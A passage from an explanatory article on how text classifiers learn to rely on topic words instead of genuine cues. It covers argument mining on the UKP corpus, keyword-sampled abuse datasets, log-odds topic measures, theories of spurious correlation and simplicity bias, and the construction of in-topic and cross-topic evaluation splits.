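# Topic words as a shortcut in text classifiers, and what in-topic and cross-topic tests show

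## What the topic-word shortcut is, and the two tests that expose it

A text classifier is a program that labels pieces of writing, for example as spam or not spam, as a favourable or unfavourable review, or as containing an argument or not. Developers usually train classifiers on examples that people have already labelled. A classifier takes the topic-word shortcut when it is meant to recognise something other than subject matter but learns to rely on words that belong to the subjects in its training examples. It will then score well as long as new texts are about the same subjects.

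Argument mining, the automatic search for arguments in text, offers a simple example. In *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021) trained classifiers on sentences about seven controversial subjects, including gun control, and then tested them on short passages from a university course in critical thinking. One passage was a question containing the words "guns" and "if". When the researchers estimated how much each word contributed to each label, "guns" counted as a sign of an argument and "if" had little weight.

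Putting more weight on "if" would not have helped with this sentence, since a question gives no reasons and the right label was "no argument". But unlike a mention of guns, "if" has at least some connection to how people reason, and it plays the same role in a debate about school uniforms.

A single sentence is only an illustration, and these classifiers were built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. But later work found a similar pattern. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested four models of the BERT family on 17 argument datasets. All four relied on content words to some degree, and their scores dropped markedly on datasets they had not been trained on.

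### What a classifier learns from labelled examples

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) introduces the problem with a bag-of-words model, the easiest kind of classifier to inspect. The model ignores word order and counts how often each word occurs in a sentence. It multiplies each count by that word's coefficient, adds the results to get a number z, and turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88.

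Training searches for the coefficients that minimize errors on the labelled examples. A word that appears mostly in favourable reviews tends to get a positive coefficient, whatever the reason it appears there. In Wang and Culotta's film reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive coefficients, but so did "spielberg" and "animated". The word "seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a more negative coefficient than "failure".

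Most text classifiers since BERT start from a language model pre-trained on a large body of unlabelled text (in BERT's case, by predicting hidden words). The model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, its internal representation, in which each word's contribution depends on the words around it. Fine-tuning adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples, which changes the weights of the whole model. A probe keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a small classifier on top. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) write a probe as ŷ = c(h(x)), where x is the input, h the frozen language model, c a linear classifier and ŷ the predicted label. A probe can also learn the shortcut, since c is trained on labelled examples, but it can only use what pre-training put into the representation.

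### The UKP argument corpus

Many studies of the shortcut use the same labelled examples, called "UKP" after the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing Lab in Darmstadt, where they were collected. For *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*, Stab, Miller and Gurevych (2018) picked eight topics at random from online lists of controversies, searched Google for each, and kept the top 50 results that the Internet Archive had stored. The pages include news reports, editorials, blogs, forum threads and encyclopedia articles.

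Seven crowd workers then labelled each sentence as a supporting argument, an opposing argument or no argument. The instructions said that an argument had to offer evidence or reasoning for or against the topic. A sentence calling for federal wage standards to be abolished therefore counts as "no argument", because it takes a side without giving a reason. Software discarded about 2,000 sentences that had no clear label, leaving 25,492.

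| Topic | Sentences | No argument | Supporting | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 3,929 | 2,427 | 680 | 822 |
| Cloning | 3,039 | 1,494 | 706 | 839 |
| Death penalty | 3,651 | 2,083 | 457 | 1,111 |
| Gun control | 3,341 | 1,889 | 787 | 665 |
| Marijuana legalization | 2,475 | 1,262 | 587 | 626 |
| Minimum wage | 2,473 | 1,346 | 576 | 551 |
| Nuclear energy | 3,576 | 2,118 | 606 | 852 |
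| School uniforms | 3,008 | 1,734 | 545 | 729 |

The labels are fairly reliable for such a difficult task. On a sample of 1,600 sentences, two expert annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.721, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement between the crowd's labels and the experts' final labels was 0.723. The mix of labels varies by topic. Opposing arguments outnumber supporting ones by more than two to one on the death penalty, while supporting arguments are more common on gun control, so a mention of executions is itself a clue to the label.

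Accuracy is a poor measure here because "no argument" makes up 56 percent of the corpus, so a program that always gave that answer would be right 56 percent of the time. Researchers mostly report macro F1 instead. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the classifier's picks that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average of F1 over the labels, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The program that always answered "no argument" would have an F1 of 0.72 on that label and 0 on the other two, for a macro F1 of 0.24.

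### Topics, shortcuts and the blurred line between them

In practice, a text's topic depends on how the dataset was built. Waldis and colleagues define a topic as the query used to collect the texts, so "gun control" covers whatever a search for gun control returned. Other datasets use a website's categories, such as the 14 headings on a debate portal, which include culture and health. When a dataset has no such grouping, researchers can run a topic model, a statistical method that clusters documents by words that tend to occur together. *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (2023), a study of classifiers that recognise genre, does this. A heading like "health" is much wider than "school uniforms", and Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the width of a topic differs in almost every dataset. How much a good score on "unseen topics" means therefore depends on how wide the topics are.

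The general notion of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows on grassland but misses a cow on a beach has learned to rely on the grass. The paper's closest parallel to the topic word is a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible on the image, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly poorly at new hospitals.

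This definition describes how a rule behaves, but sorting individual words requires a criterion that applies before any test. Wang and Culotta call the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label, and spurious otherwise. For example, their data contain a favourable sentence that finds it "refreshing" to see a certain kind of film and a nearly identical unfavourable one that finds it "rare". Replacing "spielberg" with "kevin" as the director's name, however, does not change the label. Two annotators who sorted words by this criterion agreed on 96 percent of them.

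Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues apply the criterion to arguments. "Jobs" and "living wages" are frequent in arguments about the minimum wage, but a sentence can mention jobs without making an argument. One can reasonably expect words like "if" and "because" to matter more. Their analysis uses a cruder grammatical division between open-class words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) and closed-class words (everything else). A computer can apply this division, and it fits the problem fairly well because closed-class words are available in any debate. When Feger and colleagues compared the vocabularies of their 17 datasets, function words and similar items overlapped by more than 73 percent from one dataset to another, while whole vocabularies overlapped by only 7 to 36 percent. The fit is still loose, because open-class words such as the verbs "proves" and "shows" also introduce claims on every subject.

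Wang and Culotta's criterion is also hard to apply to some words. "Fantastic" in a film review is plainly genuine, while Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues consider "Shrek" plainly spurious. The film was popular when the training data was gathered, and a classifier that treats its title as praise will do worse on another platform or in another decade. But they leave "Hollywood" and "anticipation" unresolved, and it is hard to see how anyone could classify them more clearly.

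"Murder" is a more awkward case. In texts on the death penalty, it can refer to the crime, which makes it a topic word, or it can condemn the punishment, which shows the writer's side. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues class it as a stance word, and they do not count stance words as spurious when the labels are supporting, opposing and no argument. If the task is only to separate arguments from everything else, the case for relying on the word is much weaker, because a person can call an execution murder without giving a reason. The same word in the same sentence can therefore be better or worse evidence depending on the labels.

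For the UKP corpus, Stab and colleagues define the task as deciding whether a sentence is an argument *for or against a given topic*, so a sentence about something else is "no argument" by definition. The word "wage" is therefore legitimate evidence that a sentence is relevant to the minimum wage. However, it cannot separate arguments from background information among relevant sentences, which is the part of the task most users care about.

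### Measuring how topic-specific a word is

None of this requires a human judgement about every word in the vocabulary, provided one is content to measure how closely a word is tied to a topic and to leave open whether it is spurious. The usual tool is the log-odds ratio. Waldis and colleagues first take the odds of a word w in a topic t:

o(w, t) = (occurrences of w in t) / (occurrences of all other words in t)

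They divide this by the word's odds in all the other topics combined and take the logarithm. A word's topic-specificity is the highest of these values across all topics.

For example, suppose "wage" occurs 300 times in 60,000 words of text on the minimum wage, and 7 times in 420,000 words on everything else. Its odds are 300/59,700, or about 0.005, on its own topic and 7/419,993, or about 0.000017, elsewhere. The odds ratio is therefore about 301, and its natural logarithm, the log-odds ratio, is about 5.7. A word that is equally common everywhere has an odds ratio of 1 and a log-odds ratio of 0. Zero is also the lowest value the measure can take, since no word can be rarer than average in every topic at once.

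The logarithm makes the measure symmetric. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) used the measure in *Fightin’ Words* to compare Democratic and Republican speeches in the US Senate, and they point out that raw odds ratios are hard to interpret because they lack this symmetry. A word four times as likely on one side scores 4, while a word four times as likely on the other scores 0.25. Taking logarithms changes these scores to 1.39 and −1.39.

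They also show where the measure goes wrong. A word that only one side uses has an infinite ratio, even if a single speaker said it once. People commonly fix this by adding a small amount, such as 0.5, to the counts, but rare words still rank near the top. On abortion, the most partisan items included the stems of "Chinese" and "bankruptcy". Monroe and colleagues recommend dividing each log-odds ratio by its estimated standard error. In the invented example, "wage" then scores about 15. A word that occurs twice on the topic and never elsewhere has a log-odds ratio of 3.6 after the 0.5 correction, but it scores only 2.3 when that ratio is divided by its standard error.

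Kawintiranon and Singh (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Masked Language Model for Stance Detection*, use a version that also draws on word counts from a background corpus to reduce the noise from rare words. Waldis and colleagues cite them as the source of their own measure, but the formula Waldis and colleagues print has no such correction. Their group of *least* topic-specific words consists of rare words such as "brigade" and "joking", although a raw ratio should rank many of these among the most topic-specific. Presumably their code treats low counts specially. Their most topic-specific group contains the kind of words one would expect, such as "cloning", "marijuana", "uranium" and "wage".

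### In-topic and cross-topic evaluation

A test on new texts may not reveal a shortcut. If developers shuffle all their sentences and set some aside for testing, "guns" will predict the label in the test sentences about as well as it did in training. Wang and Culotta make this point about "spielberg", and Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that nobody can tell a shortcut from the intended rule using test data from the same distribution as the training data. Testing on unseen texts about the training topics is called in-topic evaluation.

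Cross-topic evaluation withholds whole topics from training. A classifier might be trained on seven of the UKP topics and tested on the eighth, where much of the vocabulary that helped it in training no longer occurs. Waldis and colleagues describe this shift as a set difference, the topic-specific words of the training texts minus those of the test texts, and expect it to be large in a cross-topic test and small in an in-topic one. The generalization gap is the in-topic score minus the cross-topic score for the same kind of model on the same task. Both scores are needed because a low cross-topic score alone could mean that the task is hard.

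Stab and colleagues ran both tests when they released the corpus, using two labels, argument and no argument. One of their models was a bidirectional LSTM, a type of neural network that predates BERT and processes a sentence word by word in both directions. Its average macro F1 was 0.721 in-topic and 0.592 cross-topic. It found 81 percent of the arguments on familiar topics but only 38 percent on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if it relied on familiar words. Yet its precision rose from 0.666 to 0.728, and Stab and colleagues take the higher precision of their neural models as a sign that the models had also learned something that arguments share across topics. The LSTM probably relied on topic words and also learned some of what arguments share.

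The results also vary widely between topics, which the average doesn't show. On the minimum wage, the network's score fell from 0.792 in-topic to 0.435 cross-topic. On cloning, it scored slightly higher cross-topic, 0.711 against 0.685, probably because each cross-topic model trained on seven topics and each in-topic model on only one. The gap between the two scores therefore combines the harm from unfamiliar vocabulary with the benefit of more training examples.

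Not every cross-topic error comes from topic words. *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (Reuver, Verberne, Morante and colleagues, 2021) lists a misclassified sentence reporting that deaths in mass shootings rose when the attacker used high-capacity magazines. The sentence supports gun control, but the model usually classified it as opposing gun control. Classifying it correctly requires knowing that gun control would restrict such magazines, and a model could lack that knowledge without having taken any shortcut.

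A small gap between in-topic and cross-topic scores can also mislead. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that some topic words carry over between closely related topics, so a classifier can pass a cross-topic test while still relying partly on topic words.

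## Theory: why training data can reward topic words

Topic words help a classifier only if topics and labels are correlated in its training data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this can happen. One is confounding, where a common cause affects both topic and label. For instance, if people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, words typical of book reviews will predict a favourable review. The other is selection, where the rule for including examples in the dataset creates the correlation. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror films will seem better liked than they are.

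### How topics and labels become correlated

Keyword sampling is a form of selection. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets are abusive, so a random sample would contain too few abusive posts to learn from. Researchers therefore search for words that tend to accompany abuse. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) queried Twitter for 17 terms, including a hashtag for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. They labelled 16,914 of the tweets they found, about a third of them as racist or sexist. They also wanted harmless tweets with the same vocabulary, and they found some, such as one arguing against a ban on Muslims. But they noticed that viewers of the show had written many of the sexist tweets.

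Topic words can also correlate with a class when each source supplies only one class. News datasets often label whole websites as reliable or unreliable and give every article its website's label. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on one such dataset. Its accuracy was 96.94 percent when they split the articles at random, and averaged 80.36 percent when the test articles came from websites absent from training. The second figure varied a lot with the choice of websites, with a standard deviation of 11.91 points over five splits. Topic words may not explain the whole drop, since a website also has a house style. The link to subject matter is easier to see in another dataset, which takes its labels from fact-checking websites. A bag-of-words model trained on its headlines treated "brad",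 "pitt" and "jenner" as signs of unreliable news, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the fact-checkers' interest in celebrity gossip.

Authors who keep to one subject have a similar effect. Nine users wrote all 1,972 racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data, so a classifier could find most of them by learning what those nine people usually discussed. The problem is just as serious in authorship verification, where a system decides whether the same person wrote two texts and can do so by checking whether they share a topic. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) counters this by training on comparisons in which the text by a different author comes from the same conversation.

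Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the correlation. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple model of biased collection. Suppose a word appears equally often with two labels in an unbiased pool. A collector keeps every example that has the word and the first label, but discards each example that has the word and the second label with probability r. Of the kept examples that contain the word, the share with the first label is then 1/(2 − r), however many examples the collector gathers.

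With r = 0.1, the share is 52.6 percent instead of 50. That deviation is about half a standard error if the word occurs 100 times, which nobody would notice, but more than five standard errors if it occurs 10,000 times. The bias is the same size in both cases, but the larger dataset gives a classifier much stronger evidence for relying on it.

### The documented case: abusive language

Wiegand and colleagues examined Waseem and Hovy's dataset because classifiers did suspiciously well on it. Many of its abusive tweets contain no abusive word, which should make them hard to recognise. But FastText, a fast, simple classifier, reached a macro F1 of 0.805, well above its scores on two other datasets that also have many abusive posts without abusive words.

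The researchers ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. They did the same for a second Twitter dataset, by Founta and others, which was sampled almost at random. The ten words most closely tied to abuse in that dataset were all insults, slurs or obscenities. In the keyword-sampled data, the ten were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". The sporting terms rank high because a large share of the tweets discussed whether women should commentate on football.

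Two further tests show that the classifier used such words. Wiegand and colleagues collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70 percent of them as abusive, but manual inspection found that at most 5 percent were. When they deleted 25 topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier, macro F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.747. Deleting the 17 original search terms instead reduced it to 0.763. The 25 words came from only the top 100 on the list, so the experiment probably understates how much of the score depended on topic.

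They also trained FastText on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. They name each dataset after its first author, except for one named after Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

| Training data | Origin | Sampling | Macro F1 on the same dataset | Average macro F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | near-random | 0.882 | 0.697 |
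| Founta | Twitter | near-random | 0.873 | 0.694 |
| Razavi | mixed | near-random | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Warner | mixed | by topic | 0.718 | 0.549 |
| Waseem | Twitter | by topic | 0.805 | 0.584 |
| Kumar | Facebook | by topic | 0.704 | 0.626 |

Every classifier did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on, and the one trained on the Waseem data lost the most. Classifiers averaged 0.77 when trained on one near-random dataset and tested on another, but 0.58 when both datasets were topic-sampled.

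It is less clear how much of this is due to sampling, because the datasets also come from different platforms. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) drew both kinds of sample from the same collection of comments, and did this for two collections. Sampling by topic lowered the F1 score for abusive posts from 0.656 to 0.520 in comments from Wikipedia and from 0.337 to 0.289 in comments on news websites. The difference between the collections was larger than the difference between sampling methods, which is a reason to be cautious about the table. This caution doesn't apply to the tests with football tweets or deleted words, because they used only Twitter data and concerned one dataset.

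### A calculation with two topics

The most accurate decision rule for a dataset can rely on topic words, so a classifier that relies on them has not necessarily been trained badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dataset has equal numbers of sentences on topics A and B. In topic A, 70 percent of the sentences are arguments, and in topic B, 30 percent are. In both topics, the word "because" occurs in 20 percent of arguments and 10 percent of other sentences, so it is a genuine sign of an argument.

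The best decision is to label a sentence an argument whenever the odds that it is one are above 1. Before checking for the word "because", these odds are 70/30 = 2.33 in topic A and 30/70 = 0.43 in topic B. If the word is present, the odds double (0.20/0.10 = 2). If it is absent, they are multiplied by 0.80/0.90 = 0.89.

| | Odds from the topic | Odds with "because" | Odds without it | Best answer |
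|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 2.33 | 4.67 | 2.07 | always "argument" |
| Topic B | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.38 | always "no argument" |
| New topic, equal classes | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.89 | "argument" only with "because" |

On the two training topics, "because" never changes the best answer. A classifier that uses only the topic is right 70 percent of the time, and no classifier that uses both the topic and "because" can do better. One therefore cannot tell from in-topic accuracy whether a classifier has learned anything about "because".

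The two classifiers do score differently on a new topic. If half the sentences there are arguments, a topic-only classifier can only guess, and gets 50 percent. A classifier that also learned "because" finds the 20 percent of arguments that contain the word and correctly rejects 90 percent of the other sentences, for an accuracy of (20 + 90)/2 = 55 percent. The generalization gap is 20 points for the first classifier and 15 for the second. So even a classifier that has learned everything it could about arguments from the training data shows a sizeable gap, because most of its in-topic score came from information that is missing in the new topic.

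Classifiers are usually trained to minimise a loss that depends on their predicted probabilities as well as their decisions, so using "because" can lower the loss even where it changes no decision. With the usual logarithmic loss, always answering 50 percent gives a loss of 0.693 per sentence. Knowing the topic reduces this to 0.611, and knowing about "because" as well reduces it to 0.602. The topic therefore lowers the loss about ten times as much as "because" does, even though "because" is the word that works in every topic.

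The example is deliberately simplified. Real sentences contain many weak cues, which together can outweigh the topic. If a second, independent word were as informative as "because", a sentence in topic B with both words would have odds of 1.71, and the best answer would change to "argument".

### What balancing leaves behind

The obvious remedy is to balance the labels within each topic. If half the sentences in topic A and half in topic B are arguments, the topic doesn't help predict the label, and "because" gives the best in-topic accuracy too, at 55 percent.

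Labels that are balanced within a topic can still be unbalanced within its subtopics. Suppose the labels for nuclear energy are balanced overall, but 70 percent of the sentences about waste are arguments and only 30 percent of those about reactor design are. If the two subtopics are equally common, a classifier can again reach 70 percent accuracy using only the words "waste" and "reactor". Balancing the labels within each subtopic would leave the same problem at the next level down. A cross-topic test might show this shortcut only as a general loss of accuracy, because a text on school uniforms mentions neither waste nor reactors.

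Balancing every individual word across the labels would not be enough either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example dataset of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get all four right by memorising the pairs, but it will misjudge "not very good" because that phrase contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would leave the model nothing to learn, since the meaning of these phrases lies in the pairs. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate level of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and keep enough of the real signal, though they accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization.

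Results outside language are also mixed. *When More is Less* (2023) studies disease classifiers trained on data from two hospitals. If one hospital has a higher disease rate, a classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut to predict the diagnosis. Equalising the disease rates often, but not always, improved performance on the patient group where the classifiers did worst.

### Disagreement over which words are spurious

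Everyone in this literature would object to a classifier that treats "football" as a sign of abuse, but they disagree about why. Their reasons matter for words that are less obviously unrelated to abuse.

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. If there are two labels, each must have a probability of 0.5 given any single word. They argue that tasks requiring real language understanding should meet this condition because context can reverse the contribution of any word. For example, "amazing" may occur mostly in favourable film reviews, but it can also be sarcastic or negated. On this view, any correlation between a word and a label is spurious, and a dataset with such correlations tests something other than competence.

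By this standard, "because" in the two-topic example is spurious too. It doubles the odds of an argument, and a reader who understood the sentence would not need that help. Gardner and colleagues found other function words linked to labels in SNLI, a dataset in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "For" and "to" had the strongest statistical link to "neither". When the researchers gave a trained model single words, a label's probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most closely tied to it than for those least tied to it. A single word is an odd input, as they admit, so the effect in full sentences may be different. But the result is a reason not to assume that function words are safe.

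Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard puts very different words in the same category. He distinguishes whether a word is informative about the label from whether the label would stay the same if the word were changed. His toy dataset has sentences about pizza and sushi, such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious". A number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly food and sentiment are associated, and a fraction (1 + α)/2 of the pizza sentences are positive. With α = 0.4, 70 percent of the pizza sentences and 30 percent of the sushi sentences are positive, as in topics A and B.

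"Pizza" is then informative, but replacing it with "sushi" does not change whether the speaker liked the meal. The correlation between the food and the label could vanish or reverse among diners with other tastes. If α became −0.4, a classifier that relied on the food would be right only 30 percent of the time. Replacing "delicious" does change the label, and its correlation with the label would fail only if the word changed meaning.

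A word can also matter to a sentence's meaning without predicting the label by itself. If speakers negated exactly half of their positive and half of their negative statements, "delicious" would occur equally often with each label, but it would still contribute to the meaning of every sentence containing it. Eisenstein concludes that informative words are everywhere, and that picking out the harmful ones requires knowledge of the task. This account of topic words is more useful than the strict one because it explains why "wage" is worse than "because". However, it requires somebody to say in advance which changes to a text should leave the label the same.

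Veitch and colleagues define invariance as a requirement on the classifier. Let Z be the property that should not affect the prediction, here the topic, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with topic z and all else equal. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two topics z and z′. Nobody can observe the same sentence written about another topic, so Veitch and colleagues look for a measurable consequence of invariance. That consequence depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

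When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text causes the label. If the link between topic and label is due to confounding, an invariant classifier must predict each label at the same rate on every topic. When a reviewer chooses a star rating first and then writes to justify it, the label causes the text. In that case, an invariant classifier must predict each label at the same rate on every topic among texts with the same true label.

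These requirements usually conflict. In the two-topic example, a classifier that only looks for "because" fails the first requirement, since it flags 17 percent of the sentences in topic A and 13 percent in topic B. It meets the second, since it flags 20 percent of arguments and 10 percent of other sentences in both topics. Enforcing the first requirement would therefore penalize the one cue that generalizes. In Veitch and colleagues' experiments with BERT on product reviews, penalties that matched the causal structure improved accuracy when the correlation changed, but slightly reduced it on the original data. In one case, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the irrelevant property.

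For argument data, it is not obvious whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. An annotator reads a sentence before labeling it, which suggests the former, but the writer presumably decided to argue before choosing the words. Eisenstein calls the question vexed. The theory also assumes that the part of the text unaffected by topic is statistically independent of topic. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be false in practice, and that their method would then discard useful information.

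*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers two measures that help decide whether a topic word is legitimate evidence. A word's probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change if the word is replaced, and its probability of sufficiency is how likely adding the word is to produce the label. The director's name in Wang and Culotta's film reviews scores low on both and is irrelevant. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with its context. Balancing the data can make a model's accuracy independent of an irrelevant word but not of a necessary one, and deleting necessary words from the model's internal representation seriously harms the model.

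By this test, the word "wage" is necessary for the UKP labels, which are tied to a given topic, but irrelevant if the label is simply "argument".

Whether a topic word is a useful cue also depends on the intended use. Gardner and colleagues grant that "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, and the same reasoning covers topic words when future texts will have the same mix of topics and labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky go further and argue that models need default assumptions because writers leave so much unsaid. Their argument seems right for facts such as who is president, but it is a weaker defence of treating "football" as a sign of abuse, because that association arose by accident from how someone searched Twitter.

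### The preference for simple cues

The explanations so far concern the data and would apply even to an ideal learner. Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. A topic word is about as simple as a cue can be, whereas recognising a reason may require combining several words.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which several features predicted the label. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. Their networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when it allowed only 95 percent accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100 percent. In the two-topic example, the topic is both the simpler and the better cue, so simplicity bias is not needed to explain the result.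 But the bias means that networks may rely on topic words even where better evidence is available.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a two-layer network. The correct label depends on a combination of two inputs, much as the sentiment of "not bad" depends on both words. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. Standard training learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, the training signal for learning the combination is weak. Accuracy approaches 100 percent on the examples where the shortcut works and 0 percent on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the combination if the shortcut were absent.

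The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. This condition may describe a dataset in which one author wrote nearly all the racist tweets, but a 70/30 split is far from meeting it. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the combination while keeping the shortcut.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simpler condition for linear models. The model favours the spurious cue when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and genuine cues in the input and α is the share of examples in which the spurious cue agrees with the label. With α = 0.7, the spurious cue must be more than 2.5 times as strong as the genuine one. Topic words could plausibly be that much stronger, since a text on the minimum wage may repeat them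 in every sentence but contain a genuine cue such as "because" once.

The amount of training data also affects which model is favored. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus extra bits for each example the model predicts imperfectly. A more complicated model takes more bits to describe, so it shortens the total only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to make up the difference. In the two-topic example, using "because" saves about 0.012 bits per sentence. If adding it to the model took 20 bits (an invented figure), it would take about 1,650 sentences to offset them.

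This suggests that small datasets are especially likely to produce topic-only classifiers, but not that more data always helps. With enough data, the best description uses every cue that predicts the training labels, including unreliable ones. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits with added colours and watermarks. As the data grew, networks moved from the simple colour cue to the shape of the digit, and in a second experiment from the shape to watermarks that were more predictive but harder to learn. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In the two-topic example, the learner would likewise keep using the topic however much data it had.

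Simplicity bias can even be an advantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares training algorithms on digit images that contain a misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which has a stronger simplicity bias than the newer algorithm Muon, did better because it relied mainly on the digit. When the pixel was bright, it relied mainly on the pixel, and Muon did better.

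Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch on images or artificial data, whereas modern text classifiers start from a pre-trained language model. Marty and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to need fewer labelled examples to use complex features, because it has already learned part of what it needs to represent them. They did not test that prediction, since their networks started from random weights.

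## How in-topic and cross-topic splits are constructed

To test for the topic-word shortcut, researchers divide their labelled examples into a training set, a development set and a test set. They use the development set to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. In-topic and cross-topic splits differ in which topics these sets share, but they often differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data or the mix of labels. These other differences can widen or narrow the generalization gap even if the classifier doesn't rely on topic words.

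### Leaving one topic out

The simplest cross-topic design withholds one topic at a time. Stab and colleagues set aside 20 percent of the sentences on each of their eight topics for testing. To get the in-topic score for cloning, for example, they trained a model on the other 80 percent of the cloning sentences, using a tenth of these as development data. To get the cross-topic score, they trained on the corresponding 80 percent of the other seven topics and tested on the same cloning test sentences. They did this for every topic, with ten training runs each because a neural network's results vary with its random starting values.

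Both models were tested on the same sentences, so the gap between them can't come from one test being harder. But the models had very different amounts of training data. For the minimum wage, the in-topic model had about 2,000 sentences, including development data, and the cross-topic model had more than 18,000.

Stab and colleagues also measured how much data on a new topic it takes to close the gap. They started with the seven other topics, added larger and larger random samples of the target topic's training sentences, and retrained the models each time. Each point on the resulting curve is an average over 80 runs, ten per topic.

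With more training data from the target topic, every model found more of the arguments but also mislabeled more non-arguments as arguments. The model that did best across topics takes the topic as an extra input and gives more weight to words related to it. Its recall rose from 0.516 with no target data to 0.802 with 30 percent of it (about 700 sentences for an average topic), slightly above the 0.793 it reached when trained on the target topic alone. The plain LSTM didn't reach its in-topic recall even with all the target data.

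Stab and colleagues conclude that models rely more on topic-related information once they have data on the target topic. The curve is consistent with that, but it would look the same if the models had only started labelling more sentences as arguments. A model that does this will find more of the real arguments and produce more false positives, whatever words it relies on. The test sets contain roughly 2,200 arguments. The best cross-topic model labelled only 1,515 sentences as arguments, and its in-topic counterpart labelled 2,662.

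Some of the improvement may also be legitimate learning about the topic. Among the arguments that the model missed, Stab and colleagues found 61 that never mentioned the topic explicitly. Some arguments about cloning, for instance, concerned waiting lists for organ donation. A model could learn from a few hundred sentences about cloning that organ donation is relevant, and judging relevance is part of the task. The curve is therefore better evidence of how much labelled data a new topic requires than of what the models learn from that data.

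### Matched folds

Waldis and colleagues removed the difference in training size. They split the same corpus into training, development and test sets three times, and each sentence was in the test set of exactly one of these splits, called folds. In the cross-topic version, they tested each topic in one fold, and within each fold they assigned the remaining topics at random to training or development. In the in-topic version, they drew sentences at random from all eight topics but made each set the same size as its cross-topic counterpart.

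Here is what one fold could look like, with an invented allocation of topics and the real sentence counts:

| Set | Sentences in both versions | Cross-topic version | In-topic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 11,865 | gun control, marijuana, minimum wage, nuclear energy | random, all eight topics |
| Development | 3,008 | school uniforms | random, all eight topics |
| Test | 10,619 | abortion, cloning, death penalty | random, all eight topics |

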